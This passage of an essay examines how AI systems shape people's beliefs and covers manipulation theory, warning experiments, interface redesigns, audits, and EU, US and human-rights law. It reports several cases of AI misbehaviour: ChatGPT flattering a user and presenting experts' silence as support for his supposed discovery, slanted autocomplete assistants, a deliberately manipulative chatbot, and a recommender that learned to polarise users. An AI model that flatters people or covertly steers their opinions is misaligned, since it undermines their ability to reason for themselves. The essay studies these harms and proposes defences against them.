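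The damage a polluted environment does depends partly on whether people can recover from it. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear opposing views, so exposure to those views can burst it. People in an echo chamber may hear opposing views but have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. Exposure can backfire there, because members expect outsiders to attack them and each attack seems to confirm what they were told.

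The slanted assistant creates a small bubble, which a friend might burst with a few good objections. Allan Brooks was in something closer to an echo chamber of one, because ChatGPT had presented the experts' silence as evidence for his discovery. A person in that position has lost some of the ability to correct a belief. On any account that values responsiveness to reasons, this loss threatens ownership of the belief more than a one-sided list of points does.

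### Steering without an aim

Suppose the writer had received the same favourable suggestions only because favourable essays were common in the assistant's training data. The leading accounts differ on whether the resulting thought would be the writer's own.

| Account | Verdict on steering by a system with no aim |
|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | The thought is the thinker's own if they stand by it |
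| No resistance to the history | The thought is the thinker's own if they would have accepted the process, and people may mind an accident less than a plot |
| Stability | The thought becomes the thinker's own once it is settled |
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation, because nobody set out to hide an influence |
| Making attitudes fall short of their ideals | Not manipulation, because nobody was trying to do so |
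| Influence without care for reasons | Possibly manipulation |

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, observes that Noggle's definition requires an agent who influences someone intentionally. On Michael Klenk's account, in the last row, manipulators influence people without regard for whether their method reveals reasons to those people, so they need not intend to mislead. Software trained only to win clicks or approval works this way, whether or not it has anything like a mind. Others say that such systems manipulate in a looser sense, or trace the fault to designers who took too little care. Those who write legal definitions of manipulation must also choose whether to require intent.

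Systems described as having "no aim" can work quite differently. An assistant that repeats the slant of its training data would make the same suggestions even if they changed nobody's mind. The recommender that learned to polarise simulated readers showed them articles because of how the articles would change them. Neither system has a conscious intention, but the recommender's behaviour depends on its effect on people, as a human manipulator's does, so the word "manipulator" fits it better than it fits the assistant.

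Even if nobody intended an AI assistant's slant, the writer's evidence is just as one-sided and needs the same correction. Intent does affect whom the writer can blame. Once a company has measured the slant and decided to leave it in place, the slant is no longer accidental, and the writer can blame the company.

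## Warnings, design changes and law as defences

A warning is the easiest defence to provide. Researchers have tested whether warnings protect people from slanted suggestions, false insights, open argument and flattery, with very different results.

### Warnings

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected their warning about the slanted writing assistant to work because similar messages had helped people resist misinformation. Dolan explains that the warning failed whether writers received it before or straight after the task.

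In an experiment with 255 people, Grimmer and colleagues found that simple warnings did not reduce false insights, and that a detailed explanation of how the insights were induced reduced them only slightly.

A warning did much better against open argument. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short text explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Their attitudes moved about 48% less (margin of error 37% to 60%) than those of people who had no warning, a reduction of about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable extra effect. General trust in AI hardly changed, so the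 warning does not seem to have worked by making people dismiss everything a chatbot writes.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some participants saw one of three banners above the chat. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second also warned that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot less and rate it as less objective, but did not reliably change how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

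That last result does not rule out a modest benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be worth having. With the two explicit banners, people rated themselves 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations less in the right, and the margins of error reach 0.19 and 0.20.

The persuasion knowledge model explains part of this pattern. The chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments usually argued against the participant's own position, so a person who had read the warning could recognise each argument as an attempt to persuade them, whereas a grey autocomplete suggestion in a half-finished sentence looks like help. But recognition can't fully explain the pattern, because people who saw the explicit banners viewed the flattering chatbot differently and were still influenced by it.

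A warning's effect may also depend on whether a person can act on it. Doubting an argument is often enough to weaken it, but a writer who knows that an assistant is biased must also think of the points it left out, and a flattered user must argue against themselves. In Enke's experiment, where participants knew the rule for working out what was missing, a reminder about missing numbers roughly halved selection neglect. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments differed in topic, wording and outcome. Researchers could test it by giving the same warning to people who debate with a slanted model and to people who write with it.

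Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that writers may need the warning at the moment the biased suggestion appears. Such warnings can work well at least in a chat, where the interface from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* removed more than three-quarters of a manipulative chatbot's influence on people's beliefs. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether it applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and a click highlighted the words that applied it and explained the tactic.

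The interface had access to the chatbot's plan for each tactic, written before the reply. Real interfaces would lack this access, since a hostile operator will not hand over its plans. When two of the researchers tried to detect tactics in the same 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. Even a perfect detector of guilt trips and false urgency would not flag a calm, true remark about keeping in touch with distant relatives. A writing assistant's slant lies in its whole series of suggestions, so a tool to detect it would have to compare what the assistant suggested with what it could have suggested.

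### Changing how suggestions appear

If a suggestion influences writers by arriving before their own idea, the assistant could wait. Bhat and colleagues propose that it complete sentences at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or stance would appear less often, in a sidebar. They also propose showing several alternatives, with signs of how each would change the surrounding text, because a single polished completion looks like the default. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends that assistants make suggestions only on request, with optional exceptions for uses such as accessibility.

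Bhat and colleagues did not test whether their design changes would protect anyone's opinions. Offering alternative suggestions would help little if they all came from a model with the same slant. Delaying suggestions looks more promising, because it gives writers time to find their own points. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites earlier research in which people judged AI suggestions more critically when they came late or only on request.

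Their own experiment tested a different kind of delay. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal, then received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately bad, such as one that cited an invented theory with fictitious references and another that recommended irrelevant data. In the main comparison of 129 students, those who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion accepted 65% of the bad ones, while those who had to write a reason for each decision accepted 41%. The students who gave reasons also accepted slightly more of the good suggestions (86% against 81%), so the requirement made them more selective without making them distrust suggestions in general.

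But the students' reasons were often superficial, and a slanted suggestion can pass this test more easily than a wrong one. P15 accepted suggestions that "weren't wrong", and could have given that as a reason each time. Having to write reasons might even increase a suggestion's influence on opinions, because writers who explain why a suggestion is good are arguing for it, and people can persuade themselves that way. Tao and colleagues measured which suggestions students accepted but did not measure what they came to believe.

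Another early-stage idea is to show writers how much they have taken from an AI system. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor with bars that rise as a draft becomes more similar to the AI text the writer has consulted. They tried it on only four students. One tried to lower the bars, while another saw how low they were and decided there was room to use the AI more. The bars measure wording, structure, meaning and sentiment, so a student can lower some of them by paraphrasing. The idea would stay in the text, and the memory experiments suggest that paraphrasing it would make the student more likely to claim it as their own.

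In a separate study with 47 people, Welzel and Vincent found that participants' answers resembled the AI's output more when it gave them a finished answer than when it gave them only key points and a structure. But participants received the finished answer for an analytical task and the outline for a creative one, so the task may explain the difference.

There is better evidence for doing the planning oneself. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* reports an experiment that put one person into a chain of AI systems that planned, wrote, reviewed and revised a text. A person at the planning stage made the texts more varied without making them less creative, and the texts remained more varied after AI wrote and revised them. A person at the final revision stage also added variety but made the texts less creative. More varied texts do not show that the writers' opinions are more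 independent, but a writer who has already planned an essay has their own points to compare with the assistant's.

Most of these studies measure what ends up in the text. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) also concerns how much people rely on an autocomplete assistant. Lower reliance does not show that people are fully protected, because the writers who accepted none of the slanted assistant's text changed their opinions too.

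### Choosing and inspecting a system

People can also protect themselves by leaving a system, such as by switching to a feed that ignores their past behaviour. The field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X suggest that switching does little to undo influence that has already happened. Using such a feed from the start should protect people better, but few do so when it isn't the default.

Browser extensions like those in the feed experiments let outsiders rearrange a feed without the platform's permission. Ordinary users could install one to get a ranking they prefer, but they would then have to trust its maker as another party selecting what they see.

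Auditors look for a slant by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results. They could test a chatbot's default framing the way Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's accounts of history, or test its instructions the way researchers tested Grok's. The Grok test depended on X having published the instructions, but reading them would not have been enough to find the cause of the slant, because the sentence responsible looked harmless.

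Most operators reveal less. *Playing with the dials of belief* observes that outsiders know little about how companies choose their assistants' settings, how often they change them or what the combined effects are. An audit can therefore go out of date the day after it appears. With a dated public record of changes to system instructions, auditors would know when to repeat their tests. They would still have to test the system's answers to find a slant that came from training.

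### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, a practice breaks this rule only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
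2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

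A writing assistant whose owner has secretly instructed it to favour one side meets the first condition and quite possibly the second. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", or drawing attention to some content so that people do not notice other content. The owner need not intend any harm. Even if every suggestion were true, the assistant would not necessarily be exempt. The guidelines take inspiration from EU consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead people if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

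The third condition is less certain. The European Commission includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but excludes minor influence and lawful persuasion. Jakesch and colleagues measured a shift in opinion that a regulator could call substantial, but a survey answer, unlike a purchase or a vote, is not obviously a decision.

The case would probably fail on the fourth condition. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which wider harm to society may make worse. Recital 29 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to important adverse effects on health or financial interests. Someone who now thinks better of social media has suffered no such effect. The owner would face a much greater legal risk if the same technique steered patients away from treatment or savers into ruinous investments.

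A feed that favours one side as a by-product of maximising engagement might also fail to meet the second condition. The guidelines exclude incidental manipulative behaviour, provided that the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. Changing the system's training objective could count as one of these precautions. The guidelines do cover systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended it. A real recommender that had learned to polarise its users to get more clicks could therefore be covered, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm.

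The harm threshold makes the ban a poor fit for influence that moves millions of people slightly. One reason for the threshold is that companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should read the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

Recent amendments to the EU AI Act address other problems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 delays some of the Act's duties and adds new bans. The bans apply from 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

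### Rules on transparency and choice

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates feeds more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can change them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour.

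A feed that ranks by predicted engagement can satisfy both articles and still favour one political side. The platform has to disclose that it predicts engagement, but Article 27 does not require it to measure which politicians benefit. A secret rule that promoted the owner's candidate would be a clearer breach, because the platform would have left an important parameter out of its explanation.

Courts can also require platforms to offer a real choice of feed. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram feeds that don't use profiling easier to reach, and to stop the apps from switching users back to profiled feeds. Regulators can also enforce access for auditors. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X had failed to give researchers proper access to public data.

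Neither article would normally apply to an assistant in a word processor, because it does not recommend items on an online platform. An assistant built into a social network is a less clear case. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, which could include risks from a slanted tool for drafting posts. But according to the Oxford Internet Institute, the researchers who tested Grok say that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act directly addresses how AI can shape opinions by drafting, editing or explaining what people post.

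In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. That could cover an assistant that recommends products for undisclosed payment, but the agency would find it much harder to act against a political slant that involves no misleading commercial claim. A rule on how platforms must order political posts would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It did not decide whether feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour are protected too.

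Some American states have focused on disclosure. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a notice when a reasonable person might otherwise think they were talking to a human. Such notices can prevent impersonation but are unlikely to protect people from flattery, since a banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

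### Freedom of thought and the power to regulate it

Human rights law protects freedom of thought, under Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 19 of the Covenant also protects the right to hold opinions without interference. States may restrict how people express their beliefs under certain conditions, but they may not interfere with the freedom to think, whatever the justification.

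In a 2021 report to the United Nations, Ahmed Shaheed, then its special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that this freedom includes protection from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. It is hard to say which alterations are impermissible. Because the right is absolute, a government could not defend an interference by showing that it did more good than harm. If every unnoticed influence counted, schools, advertisements and newspaper front pages would all be suspect. A threshold high enough to permit these would probably also permit a few slanted suggestions, but it might still prohibit a system that controlled most of what a person read and hid the alternatives.

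These treaties mainly bind states, so a user can't simply sue a platform under them. But the treaties can require governments to protect people from companies, and they affect how courts read other laws. In its guidelines, for example, the Commission says that the AI Act must be interpreted in light of fundamental rights.

They also limit what governments may do in the name of protection. A regulator that could order a feed to be balanced would have to decide which views deserve a place in it and how prominent each should be. No arrangement is neutral, so the regulator would itself be shaping the context, with legal force and across every platform at once. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, combine protection with control. They require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations, much as Article 38 does, but also require the algorithms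 to uphold "mainstream value orientations".

Some rules give the state more power over what people think about than others. Officials can enforce a duty to publish instructions, offer another ranking or admit independent auditors without deciding what people should think about. A ban on harmful slants requires them to make that judgement, unless the law defines harm by something other than the opinion, such as injury or financial loss. The AI Act's harm threshold therefore leaves many people unprotected from small shifts in their views, but it also gives officials less room to punish views they dislike. Audits carry a similar but smaller risk, because whoever chooses the test questions decides which slants are found. Several auditors with different politics, working from the same published instructions, would be safer than one official body.
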